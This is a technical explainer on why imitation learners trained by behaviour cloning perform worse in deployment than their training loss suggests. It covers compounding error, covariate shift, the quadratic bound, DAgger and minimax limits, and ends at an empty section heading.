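# The gap between training loss and deployment loss in imitation learning

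## What imitation learning measures in training and in deployment

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. Engineers use it where examples are easier to collect than rules are to write, as in steering a car or moving a robot arm. During training, as in ordinary supervised learning, the program receives a recorded situation and outputs an action, and an algorithm adjusts the program to bring its actions closer to the person's.

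Training reduces the program's error on situations the human demonstrator met. Once the program acts by itself, its own actions help determine which situations it meets next, and its error on those can be much larger. More data does not always help. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game in which pegs strike a ball, reports the effect of giving a small neural network 60 times more human play, an increase from 80,000 time steps to 5 million. On held-out human play, the share of variation in the moves that the network could predict rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but its results in actual play stayed flat, at roughly 0.015 goals per episode below the expert.

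The explanation given with the benchmark is compounding error, in which early mistakes lead to positions where more mistakes follow. If that is right, better data or a shorter task might close the gap. But a floor, meaning a loss that no amount of training data removes, would also produce a flat line across a 60-fold increase in data. Telling the two apart requires exact definitions.

### The terms, in one example

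Suppose a person drives a car while a computer records the camera images and the position of the steering wheel. A model then learns from the recording to keep the car in its lane.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position in its lane, its heading, its speed and the curve of the road ahead. A camera captures only part of this, but much of the theory treats the model's input as the state. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, here a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

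The driver is the *expert*, whose policy, π*, anyone can watch in use but nobody can write down. An expert can also be a program. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, for example, Kieto (2026) trained a simulated car on drives by the simulator's built-in autopilot. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states with the expert's action in each, and n is the number of demonstrations. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one episode of the task. Kieto's car makes 20 decisions a second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200. The *imitator* is the learned policy, π̂. A *rollout* is one episode in which a policy chooses the actions and those actions affect which states come next.

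*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to train an imitator from demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how the learner splits the demonstrations into state-action pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the policy in small batches to lower its average error. The learner has no further contact with the expert or the road. Shuffling discards the order of events, which matters in deployment but does little harm in training because the recorded states stay the same whatever the model predicts.

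Three measures of error are common. The *0-1 loss* is one if the imitator's action differs from the expert's and zero otherwise. *Squared loss* is the square of the distance between the two actions, so a steering error of two degrees produces four times the loss of a one-degree error. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. It suits policies that output probabilities.

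### Two averages of the same error

Write ℓ(s) for the imitator's error in state s. Let p(s) be the share of time steps the expert spends in state s, averaged over many episodes, and let q(s) be the share the imitator spends there when it drives. Then:

in-distribution loss: ε = Σ p(s) · ℓ(s)

deployment loss per step = Σ q(s) · ℓ(s)

Both sums run over all states, and the imitator's error in any given state is the same in both because the imitator is the same. The sums differ only in how they weight the states. A small example with invented figures shows how much the weights can matter.

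| Position of the car | Imitator's error rate, ℓ(s) | Expert's share of time, p(s) | Imitator's share of time, q(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre of the lane | 1% | 99% | 70% |
| Near the edge | 30% | 1% | 20% |
| Across the line | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Weighted average error | | 1.3% | 15.7% |

In a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, the first average corresponds to about 15 disagreements with the expert and the second to about 188. The expert never crosses the line, so the error rate there doesn't affect the first average, whether it is zero or 100%.

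Multiplying the second average by H gives the deployment loss for a whole episode. If a step costs one when the imitator disagrees with the expert and zero otherwise, this product equals the extra cost of letting the imitator drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also allow other costs, such as time spent outside the lane, as long as each step costs between zero and one.

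Ross and colleagues take the second average as the true goal and describe the traditional method as minimising the first. The second is hard to minimise directly because q changes whenever the policy changes, and the only way to sample from q is to run the policy. The optimisation is also harder because, even if the loss is convex at every state, its average may not be once the weights depend on the policy.

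Testing on data kept out of training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not detect the problem, because held-out demonstrations also come from the expert and so give another estimate of the first average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task. Kieto held out 30% of each recording for validation and used the resulting score only to check the fit, not as evidence that the car could drive.

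### Why the imitator meets different states

Three things determine which states occur: where episodes start, how the environment responds to actions, and which policy is acting. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, then the states at one step follow from those at the step before:

qₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ qₜ(s) · π̂(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

with the sum running over all states s and actions a. The same equation gives the expert's states once π* replaces π̂. So the imitator can end up in different states on exactly the same road, in the same car, simply because it steers differently.

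The model's own actions cause this shift. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that it can make the worst-case loss grow with the square of the horizon. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from driving. A person who is braking is usually still braking a fraction of a second later, so a model that receives the previous action as an input can predict the current one very well by repeating it. The previous action is always the expert's during training, but in deployment it is the model's own. If the model brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input that leads it to brake again.

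Spencer and colleagues attribute this failure to a change in how often each state occurred, rather than to the model confusing cause and effect, as some researchers had. In the experiments they examined, the model received every variable that mattered, and the right action in each state was the same in training as in deployment. They argue that plain behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every state. However, they concede that if the expert acts on something the model cannot observe, performance can stay poor no matter how much data there is.

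The other source of the difference is a change in the environment since the recordings were made. A car might start its trips in a new town, or its tyres might be worn. The imitator would then encounter unfamiliar states even if it had copied the expert perfectly on the old roads.

*Covariate shift* is a change in which states occur while the right action in each state stays the same. Both the imitator's own errors and a new town can cause it. *Dynamics shift* is a change in how the environment responds to actions, represented by a change in P in the equation above. For example, the same turn of the wheel moves a car differently on ice. Dynamics shift affects which states occur, but it can also change which action is right, so copying what the driver did on dry asphalt may be wrong.

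### What "worst case" means

Suppose the car never crosses the line in any of the n demonstrations. Those recordings are consistent with many different environments. The verge might be level, so that almost any steering brings the car back, or there might be a ditch. Two drivers could also have left identical recordings even if, after crossing the line, one would brake and the other would steer back sharply.

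The worst-case loss of an imitator is its largest deployment loss over all problems (combinations of environment and expert) that fit the demonstrations. Some theorems use a looser requirement and take the maximum over all problems on which the imitator's in-distribution loss is ε. An upper bound on the worst-case loss holds for every such problem, whereas a bad worst case means only that the imitator does badly on at least one. When Ross and colleagues write "there exist problems such that" a policy with small training error does badly, they make no claim about how common those problems are.

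After training on about 3.3 hours of driving, Kieto's car drove for hours without a collision, including on routes held out from training. It was alone on the road, and the author reports the result from observation, without a systematic score. The autopilot's drives began off-centre by up to 25 centimetres and three degrees, so the recordings included some small corrections.

### ALVINN and the shifted road images

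Researchers have known about the problem of missing corrections since the earliest work on neural-network driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a Carnegie Mellon University project that steered a modified Chevrolet van called the Navlab. Pomerleau described the first version in *ALVINN* in 1988. The network learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than from a human driver. After training, it steered the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau was already considering training on live human driving, and warned that the network would then need examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

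The next version did learn from a person. Its network received a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels and learned to output the driver's current steering direction. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a human driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the network never receives an image from a badly placed van, although it will occasionally stray when it drives. In the notation above, p(s) is close to zero for off-centre views and q(s) is not.

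Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. To keep the perspective right, the software moved the near road at the bottom of the image further than the distant road at the top. It then corrected the driver's steering direction for each new position. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant with random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to six degrees. In this variant, the "correct" steering was whatever would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

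Each original image and its 14 altered copies replaced 15 older images in a store of 200, and the network made one training pass through the store. The store also kept a long straight stretch of road from filling the training data with near-identical images, which would have made the network lose what it had learned about curves. About 50 rounds were enough, or roughly five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Individual networks drove for up to half a mile on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

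The shifted images added states the driver had avoided, which changed how much each state counted in the average training loss. More recordings of the same careful driving would have supplied few such states. But for the method to work, Pomerleau had to know in advance which states were missing and be able to calculate the right action in them from geometry.

Training on images shifted sideways did not cover other kinds of change. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in the original direction, but when the van went back the other way, the ditch was on the left and the network swerved from one side of the road to the other. The surroundings were different before the network made any steering error, and the van still responded to the wheel as before, so this was covariate shift from a changed environment,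 without dynamics shift. Shifting the images could not have prepared the network for this because the ditch stayed to the right of the road in every copy.

### When the two averages can come apart

Sometimes the difference between the two averages is negligible. The theory tests three conditions under which it may not be.

A low training loss ε does not usefully limit the chance of disagreement in deployment when the task is long compared with 1/ε. Under the 0-1 loss, an imitator with ε = 0.01 disagrees with the expert about once in 100 steps on the expert's states, or once every five seconds at 20 decisions a second. Until its first disagreement, the imitator takes the same actions as the expert, so it visits only states the expert would have visited. The chance of any disagreement in a rollout of H steps is therefore at most Hε. For one second of driving, this bound is 20%. For one minute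 it is 12, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The training loss can also be weaker than exact agreement. Steering is continuous, so an imitator will almost never match the driver's angle exactly. Kieto's model had a small average steering error, about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the argument about the first disagreement no longer applies when there is a tiny disagreement at nearly every step. Performance then depends on whether small deviations die out or grow. The training loss may not track the size of these deviations. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that for two kinds of robot policy, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, the loss and the error in the actions moved in opposite directions.

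The remaining condition is that the imitator reaches states the demonstrations never covered. Suppose instead that the imitator visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, so that q(s) ≤ C · p(s) everywhere. Then

Σ q(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ C · Σ p(s) · ℓ(s) = C · ε

and a small training error does limit the deployment loss. Spencer and colleagues build their method on this assumption. In the table above, the ratio q(s)/p(s) is 20 near the edge of the lane, which is large but finite. Across the line p(s) is zero, no value of C is big enough, and another thousand hours of recordings from a driver who never crosses the line would leave it at zero.

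## How small errors add up over an episode

Even if the imitator can reach states that the demonstrations never covered, we can put an upper bound on its deployment loss by assuming the worst about those states. Ross and Bagnell derived their quadratic bound this way.

### The quadratic bound

Let J(π) be the expected total cost when a policy π acts for H steps, with each step costing between zero and one. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the imitator's average 0-1 loss on the expert's states is ε. Then:

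J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

The deployment loss, J(π̂) − J(π*), is therefore at most H²ε. This bound holds in any environment, no matter how badly the imitator behaves after it leaves the expert's states.

The proof follows the imitator up to its first mistake. Suppose the expert and the imitator each run from the same starting state and face the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. Let εₜ be the imitator's error rate on the states the expert reaches at step t. The average of εₜ over all H steps is ε.

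Up to the first disagreement, both pass through the same states and pay the same costs, so the probability that it comes at step t is at most εₜ. From that step on, assume that the imitator pays one at every step and that the expert would have paid nothing. Counting step t, there are H − t + 1 such steps. Adding up over all t gives:

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ Σ εₜ · (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ εₜ = H · Hε = H²ε

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. The second factor disappears in some tasks. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks such as robot grasping, where an episode is scored only on success or failure at the final step. If the environment is deterministic and the expert always succeeds, the imitator's failure rate is at most Hε. With an error rate of 0.001,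 a grasp that takes 100 steps fails at most 10% of the time.

The theorem also extends to experts who vary their actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves a version in which ε is the average distance between the expert's action probabilities and the imitator's.

### A task with no way back

Suppose that the imitator's error rate on the expert's states is 0.001 at every step, and that every step from the first mistake onward is bad. The chance that the first mistake has happened by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up from t = 1 to t = H gives the expected number of bad steps:

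Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = H − (1 − ε) · [1 − (1 − ε)^H] / ε

For H = 100, (1 − ε)^H is 0.9048, and the sum is 100 − 0.999 × 0.0952 / 0.001, or about 4.9 steps. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Horizon, H | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected bad steps | Share of the episode | Bound, H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 90% | 100,000 |

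The imitator is equally accurate in all three rows. In the short task, most episodes contain no mistake. In the longest task, the first mistake comes after about 1,000 steps on average, and the remaining 9,000 or so are lost.

The bound is about twice the true figure in the first row. In the last row it is ten times the episode length, so it is uninformative. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the limit as the smaller of H and H²ε, up to a constant.

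### Two problems that reach the bound

No proof could replace H² with a lower power of H, because the loss grows that fast in some problems. Kääriäinen described one in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. The program receives the previous correct item as input during training, but its own previous prediction at test time.

The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) give a similar example with two buttons, marked 0 and 1. At each step the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. On the first step, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, a 0 means the correct button is the same as last time, and a 1 means it has switched.

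An expert that never makes a mistake can follow this rule by looking at the button it has just pressed. If an imitator copies the rule and slips once, it then works from a wrong button, so following the rule perfectly produces wrong answers until a second slip corrects the error.

If the imitator slips with probability ε at each step, it is wrong at step t whenever it has slipped an odd number of times. The probability of this is [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ] / 2. Adding up over H steps gives the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen:

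expected mistakes = H/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

When Hε is small, the expected number of wrong steps is close to H²ε/2. With ε = 0.001, the imitator is wrong on 4.7% of steps for H = 100, 28% for H = 1,000 and 48% for H = 10,000. The share never passes one half because a slip eventually becomes as likely to undo an earlier slip as to put the imitator in the wrong.

The other example, from Ross and Bagnell, needs only three states to produce a total cost of (1 − Hε) · J(π*) + H²ε. The episode starts in a state with a choice between left and right. The expert turns left into a good state and stays there. An imitator that turns right enters a bad state with no exit and incurs a cost of one at every step, including the turn.

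Suppose the imitator turns right with probability Hε and makes no mistakes in the good state. The expert spends one step in H at the fork, so the imitator's average error on the expert's states is Hε / H = ε. The imitator has the same total loss as the expert with probability 1 − Hε, and a total loss of H with probability Hε. If the expert's loss is zero, the imitator's expected extra loss is exactly H²ε. This is twice the extra loss that the same ε causes when errors are spread evenly over a long episode, because every mistake happens at the first step, where it adds the most loss.

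The fork example also applies to tasks without a fixed end. For these tasks, theorists usually multiply the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, so that 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. In an example from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), each step after the fork is worth either plus or minus one, depending on the branch. The expert chooses the better branch 90% of the time and the imitator 85%. For γ = 0.99, the fork has a weight of 0.01 in the discounted average, so the average difference between the two policies is 0.0005, but the imitator's total discounted reward is lower by 9.9.

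These examples show how bad a policy with error ε can be, but they do not explain why a learner would end up with such a policy. In Ross and Bagnell's example, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning reaches zero loss after a single demonstration, because the learner has then seen the right turn. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a statement about the ratio of deployment loss to 0-1 loss, which is of order H² in the worst case. Determining whether every learner must suffer quadratic growth when demonstrations are limited requires a different kind of proof.

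### Amplification without a floor

Under the theorem, a small training error can be amplified into a much larger deployment loss. For a fixed horizon, however, H²ε falls to zero as ε does, so removing the training error also removes the loss. In the task with no way back, with H = 1,000, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the share of bad steps from 37% to about 5%, and another tenfold cut reduces it to 0.5%.

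*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) proves that if the imitator's error rate is ε, the gap in value between expert and imitator is at most of order √ε, and at most of order ε when the expert is close to optimal.

The accuracy required can still be very high. The theorem guarantees that at most 1% of steps are bad only if Hε is at most 0.01. For the one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, this allows about one disagreement per 120,000 steps on the expert's states. A developer might collect a lot of data, see the training loss fall steadily, and still be far from this level.

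When ε is small, the share of bad steps in the task with no way back depends almost entirely on the product Hε:

share of bad steps ≈ 1 − (1 − e^(−Hε)) / (Hε)

If H grows in proportion to 1/ε, the product εH stays the same, and so does the share of the task lost. An imitator with ε = 0.001 loses 37% of a 1,000-step task, and one with ε = 0.0001 loses 37% of a 10,000-step task. Someone who lengthened the task this way for each new model would see the same percentage loss every time, which would look like a floor. If H grew more slowly than 1/ε, the share would fall to zero. The total number of bad steps falls only if H grows more slowly than 1/√ε, which is a stricter condition.

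*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests treating H as an effective horizon, based on how long one mistake can go on causing others, rather than as the literal number of decisions. A car that makes 20 decisions a second has twice as many steps per minute as one that makes 10, but this alone does not double the time it takes to get back into its lane.

A real floor could also come from ε. If the model is too simple to copy the expert, or cannot observe something the expert reacts to, ε may stay above zero however many demonstrations are added. Under the theorem, this remaining error can be amplified like any other.

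A lack of improvement in play is not enough to tell these cases apart. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the network trained on 60 times more data still left a third of the variation in the human players' moves unexplained. The 0-1 theorem does not apply directly to continuous moves, but by analogy, amplification could have hidden the improvement if the network made many errors per episode both before and after the extra training. The result would then be weak evidence about what happens when the error is close to zero.

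### Recoverability

The quadratic bound assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. But on an ordinary road, a driver who takes over a drifting car can usually steer it back within seconds. *Recoverability* measures how much this kind of correction limits the damage from a mistake.

If the imitator takes one action and the expert controls every later step, the expected cost may be higher than if the expert had been in control from the start. The recoverability constant u is the largest possible increase, over every state the imitator visits and every action it might choose there. When u is small, a mistake adds little to the expected cost as long as the expert takes over right after it.

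In the three-state problem, u equals H because even an expert cannot leave the bad state. If the expert needs 40 steps to bring a car back to its lane and the error has no effect after that, u is at most about 40. When the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most one. Ross and colleagues also show that u stays bounded, however long the task, if the effects of earlier states fade exponentially while the expert drives. For instance, if 10% of the remaining effect disappears at each step, the total is roughly ten steps' worth of cost.

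Now let ε′ be the imitator's average 0-1 loss on its own states, rather than the expert's. Ross and colleagues prove that:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uHε′

This proof replaces the expert with the imitator one step at a time. Let Jₜ be the expected cost when the imitator acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. J₀ is then the expert's cost, and the cost after H replacements is the imitator's. The difference between them is the sum of the changes from each replacement:

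J(π̂) − J(π*) = Σ (Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁)

The two arrangements in each bracket differ only in who acts at step t. In both, the imitator controls every earlier step, so they reach step t with the same distribution of states, and the expert controls every later step. If the imitator and the expert choose the same action at step t, the costs are equal; otherwise they differ by at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the probability of disagreement at step t on the imitator's own states, and the H brackets add up to at most uHε′.

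If u is 40, H is 1,200 and ε′ is 0.0001, the extra loss over the episode is at most 4.8 steps. With the same error rate on the expert's states, the quadratic bound is 144 steps.

But low training error on the expert's states does not guarantee a small ε′, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the button machine also has a warning light that comes on after each wrong press. An expert who saw the light would press the correct button next, so u would be one. The expert never makes a mistake, though, so the light never comes on in the demonstrations, and an imitator trained only on them gets no examples of how to respond to it. Its error can be 0.1% on the expert's states and 28% on its own, as in the original problem with H = 1,000. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable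 for learners restricted to recorded demonstrations, even when u is small.

### Training on the imitator's own states

The learner therefore needs the expert's actions in states that its own policy reaches. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), the main advantage of interactive methods is that rollouts during training expose the learner to the states it will face at test time, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

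Ross and Bagnell proposed two such methods in 2010. The first, *forward training*, trains a separate policy for each step of the task. The learner trains the first policy on the expert's actions at the start. It then runs that policy for one step, hands control to the expert, and trains the second policy on what the expert does next. Each later policy is trained the same way, in states reached by running all the policies before it. Every policy is therefore trained on the same distribution of states it encounters in deployment, so the average training loss equals the average deployment loss.

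The drawback is that a one-minute drive would require 1,200 policies, trained in order. Training cannot stop early because the later steps would have no policy.

The second method, *SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), doesn't need a separate policy for each step. The expert chooses every action at first, and learned policies gradually take over. In each round, the learner trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits, then gives that policy a share of the expert's remaining decisions. If the first policy receives 10% of all decisions, the second receives 9% and the third 8.1%. After 20 rounds, the expert still makes about 12% of the decisions. At the end, the algorithm removes the expert and scales up the other shares.

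SMILe can guarantee a loss that grows almost in proportion to H on some problems, but only if the share transferred in each round is of order 1/H² and the number of rounds is of order H² log H. For a 100-step task, that is about 46,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. The final policy is also a random mixture that includes some of the weaker policies from early rounds, which can make its control unstable.

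### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 to produce a single policy that does not act at random. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task. In every state it reaches, the expert gives the action it would have taken there. The algorithm records this action as a label, but the car follows the policy's own choice.
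3. The algorithm adds the new states and labels to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. The learner trains a new policy on the combined data, and the process returns to step 2.

After a chosen number of rounds, K, the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation.

If an early policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next dataset includes views from the edge, along with the expert's steering back to the centre. The policy's own driving determines which states to add, so nobody has to know in advance which views are missing, as they did with Pomerleau's shifted images. Keeping the old data ensures that the new policy can still drive near the centre.

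Early policies may perform so badly that they reach states a better policy would never visit. DAgger can therefore let the expert control a random fraction of the steps while it collects data, as long as this fraction's average over all rounds falls towards zero. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest choice, giving the expert control only in the first round, often worked best. In their experiments with two video games, DAgger outperformed behaviour cloning and SMILe.

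### Why the method works

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, the study of algorithms that must make a choice in each round before observing its loss. An algorithm's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm's regret falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In DAgger, the choice in round i is a policy π̂ᵢ. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of a policy π on the states that π̂ᵢ visits. When the chosen policy is scored by its own round, ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ), the result is its loss on its own states. Write ε_K for the lowest average loss that any one candidate policy achieves over all K rounds, and γ_K for the average regret. Then:

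(1/K) · Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_K + γ_K

At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so some π̂ᵢ has a loss of at most ε_K + γ_K on the states it visits. That policy may not be the last one, so the algorithm uses validation to choose a policy. Picking a policy from the sequence at random and running it for a whole episode has the same guarantee in expectation.

The remaining step is to show that γ_K becomes small. Training on all the data so far is an online algorithm called *follow the leader*, since it always picks the policy that would have done best up to that point. It is no-regret if the loss is bounded and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction of the policy's parameters. Adding one more round to a large dataset then moves the minimum only slightly, and γ_K shrinks roughly as 1/K.

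After a number of rounds of order uH, up to logarithmic factors, the regret contributes only a constant to the total cost. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives the main theorem, in which some policy in the sequence satisfies:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uHε_K + O(1)

The O(1) term does not grow with the horizon. Besides strong convexity, the theorem assumes that the training loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and that the algorithm collects unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a constant number of rollouts per round, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ after on the order of u²H² log(1/δ) rounds. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in the two games, far fewer than this bound would suggest for episodes of a hundred steps or more.

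The convexity condition holds for a linear policy trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights, as in the racing game. It does not generally hold for the weights of a neural network. Bagnell acknowledges that formal results covered only settings with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel methods, but reports that DAgger often worked well in other settings.

### Where the guarantee becomes weak

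DAgger's bound is useful only if ε_K is small. Bagnell describes two possible outcomes. Either the combined learning problem becomes too hard to solve with low error, or one of the policies matches the expert with only about Hε errors over the episode. The first outcome is possible because the combined data covers every state that any of the policies visited, including the bad early policies. A simple model might fit normal driving well but be unable to fit emergency corrections as well.

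*Realizability* is the assumption that the learner's set of candidate policies contains the expert's policy. If it holds and the labels are accurate, the best error in hindsight, ε_K, is zero because the expert's policy has zero 0-1 loss on every dataset. Bagnell considers the assumption far too strict in general. Without it, ε_K can remain positive after any number of rounds because of the limits of the model. DAgger reduces how much this error is amplified but cannot remove the error itself.

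The guarantee also loses its advantage when u is of order H, because the bound uHε_K then grows with the square of the horizon, as it does for behaviour cloning. If the car has gone into a deep ditch, knowing what the expert would do next doesn't help. The only useful label is the one from before the car left the road. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that being able to query the expert does not improve the worst case over all problems.

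Labels can be a further source of error. In DAgger, the expert has to choose actions for states it may never have been in. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could calculate a good action anywhere. Labeling is harder for a human driver, who turns a wheel that has no effect on the car and so cannot see whether one correction was too strong or too weak before giving the next.

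Suppose the labels differ from what the expert would do in a fraction η of the states the imitator visits. The imitator can disagree with the expert only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its true error on those states is at most its error against the labels plus η. This raises the limit on the extra loss by uHη. With u = 10, H = 1,200 and an error of 0.001 against the labels, the limit is 12 if the labels are perfect and 132 if 1% of them are wrong.

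Random labelling mistakes may average out over many similar states. But if the labeller always made the same mistake, such as steering back too sharply from the edge, the learner would copy it more accurately as the data grew, and the extra loss would remain.

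## What any learner can guarantee from finite demonstrations

The bounds so far limit the deployment loss that an error rate ε can cause. They do not show how small ε becomes after n demonstrations, or whether a better learner than behaviour cloning could avoid quadratic growth in that loss. Theorists have answered both questions for tasks with a finite number of actions, where the imitator acts in the same environment as the expert. With continuous actions, the imitator cannot match the expert exactly, so guarantees based on exact agreement fail.

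### What a minimax lower bound rules out

Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem does not limit what a learner can achieve with data, since behaviour cloning solves it after a single demonstration.

A *minimax lower bound* does set such a limit. Here the "learner" is the whole procedure that turns n demonstrations into a policy. The bound has the form:

for every learner, there is a problem on which J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≥ L

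Work in this area counts reward instead of cost, so J is now the expected total reward and the deployment loss is J(π*) − J(π̂). E is the average over the random demonstrations. The learner is fixed before the problem is chosen because, for any single problem, a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs that problem's expert has no loss.

To prove such a bound, theorists usually draw the problem at random and calculate the average loss of the best possible learner. If that average is at least L, then every learner, however it works, loses at least L on some problem.

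Rajaraman and colleagues took this approach in 2020 and compared three kinds of access:

- With demonstrations only, the learner receives n recorded episodes and has no other contact with the task.
- With known dynamics, the learner also has the exact probability of every starting state and every transition, as it might from a perfect simulator.
- With an expert on call, the learner has no recordings. It runs n episodes itself and can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches.

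The task has |S| states, and the reward at each step is between zero and one. The expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, and this assumption matters a great deal.

### A problem made of rare states

The hard problem has one common state, one bad state and |S| − 2 rare states. The environment draws a state at random at the start of the episode and after every correct action. Each rare state has probability 1/(n + 1), the bad state has probability zero, and the common state has the remaining probability.

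In every state except the bad one, the expert's action earns a reward of one. Any other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, where there is no reward and no exit. The expert therefore earns H in total. The expert's action for each state at each step is drawn independently at random to make it unpredictable.

Consider one rare state at one step, say step 7. The demonstrations contain n draws for step 7, and all of them miss this state with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is slightly above 1/e, or 37%. The learner then has no information about which action is right there or where any action leads. If there are |A| possible actions, its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, which is at least one half. Adding up over the rare states, the chance of a fatal mistake at any one step is about:

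(|S| − 2)/(n + 1) · (1/e) · (1 − 1/|A|)

The probability of a mistake at any given step is of order |S|/n. The mistake can happen at any of H steps, and the learner then loses the reward for all remaining steps, which is also of order H. The expected loss is therefore of order |S|H²/n, up to a maximum of order H.

The figures below are for ten rare states and two actions. They give the loss of the best possible learner.

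| Demonstrations, n | Horizon, H | Chance of a fatal mistake per step | Expected steps without reward | Share of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.18% | 8.7 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.18% | 33 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.092% | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.018% | 87 | 8.7% |

Doubling the horizon almost quadruples the loss, and doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. If both grow tenfold, the share of the episode lost stays the same.

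The table uses a different problem for each value of n, because the probability of a rare state depends on n. On any one of these problems, the loss falls much faster as n grows. Suppose each rare state's probability stays at 1/1,001 while n rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance that the demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step falls from 37% to about 0.005%, and the expected loss over 100 steps falls from 8.7 steps to about 0.001. The lower bound for 10,000 demonstrations is much higher, about 0.9 steps, because it comes from a problem with rarer states. A minimax rate is therefore a poor forecast of the learning curve on a single task.

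### Why behaviour cloning matches the bound

Other arrangements of rare states cannot be much worse. A state that the expert visits with probability p at some step adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected chance of reaching, at that step, a state the demonstrations missed. This product is small when p is large, because the demonstrations probably include the state, and when p is tiny, because the imitator probably won't reach it. It peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), the value in the hard problem, and never exceeds 4/(9n).

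Behaviour cloning copies the expert in every state it has seen, so if the expert is deterministic, it can go wrong only in the states it has missed. Adding up over |S| states gives an expected error rate of at most 4|S|/(9n) on the expert's states. The quadratic bound then gives:

J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ H²ε ≤ (4/9) · |S|H²/n

With 12 states, 1,000 demonstrations and H = 100, this limit is 53 steps, compared with 8.7 steps in the hard problem. The constants differ, but no learner's worst-case loss can scale better with |S|, H and n than behaviour cloning's does.

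The number of actions does not appear in the limit because one demonstration in a state is enough to show the right action there. It does matter in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In their 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues quote a best possible loss of order √(H³|S||A|/n) for reinforcement learning and conclude that a good teacher helps much more than step-by-step rewards.

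### Why asking the expert does not help here

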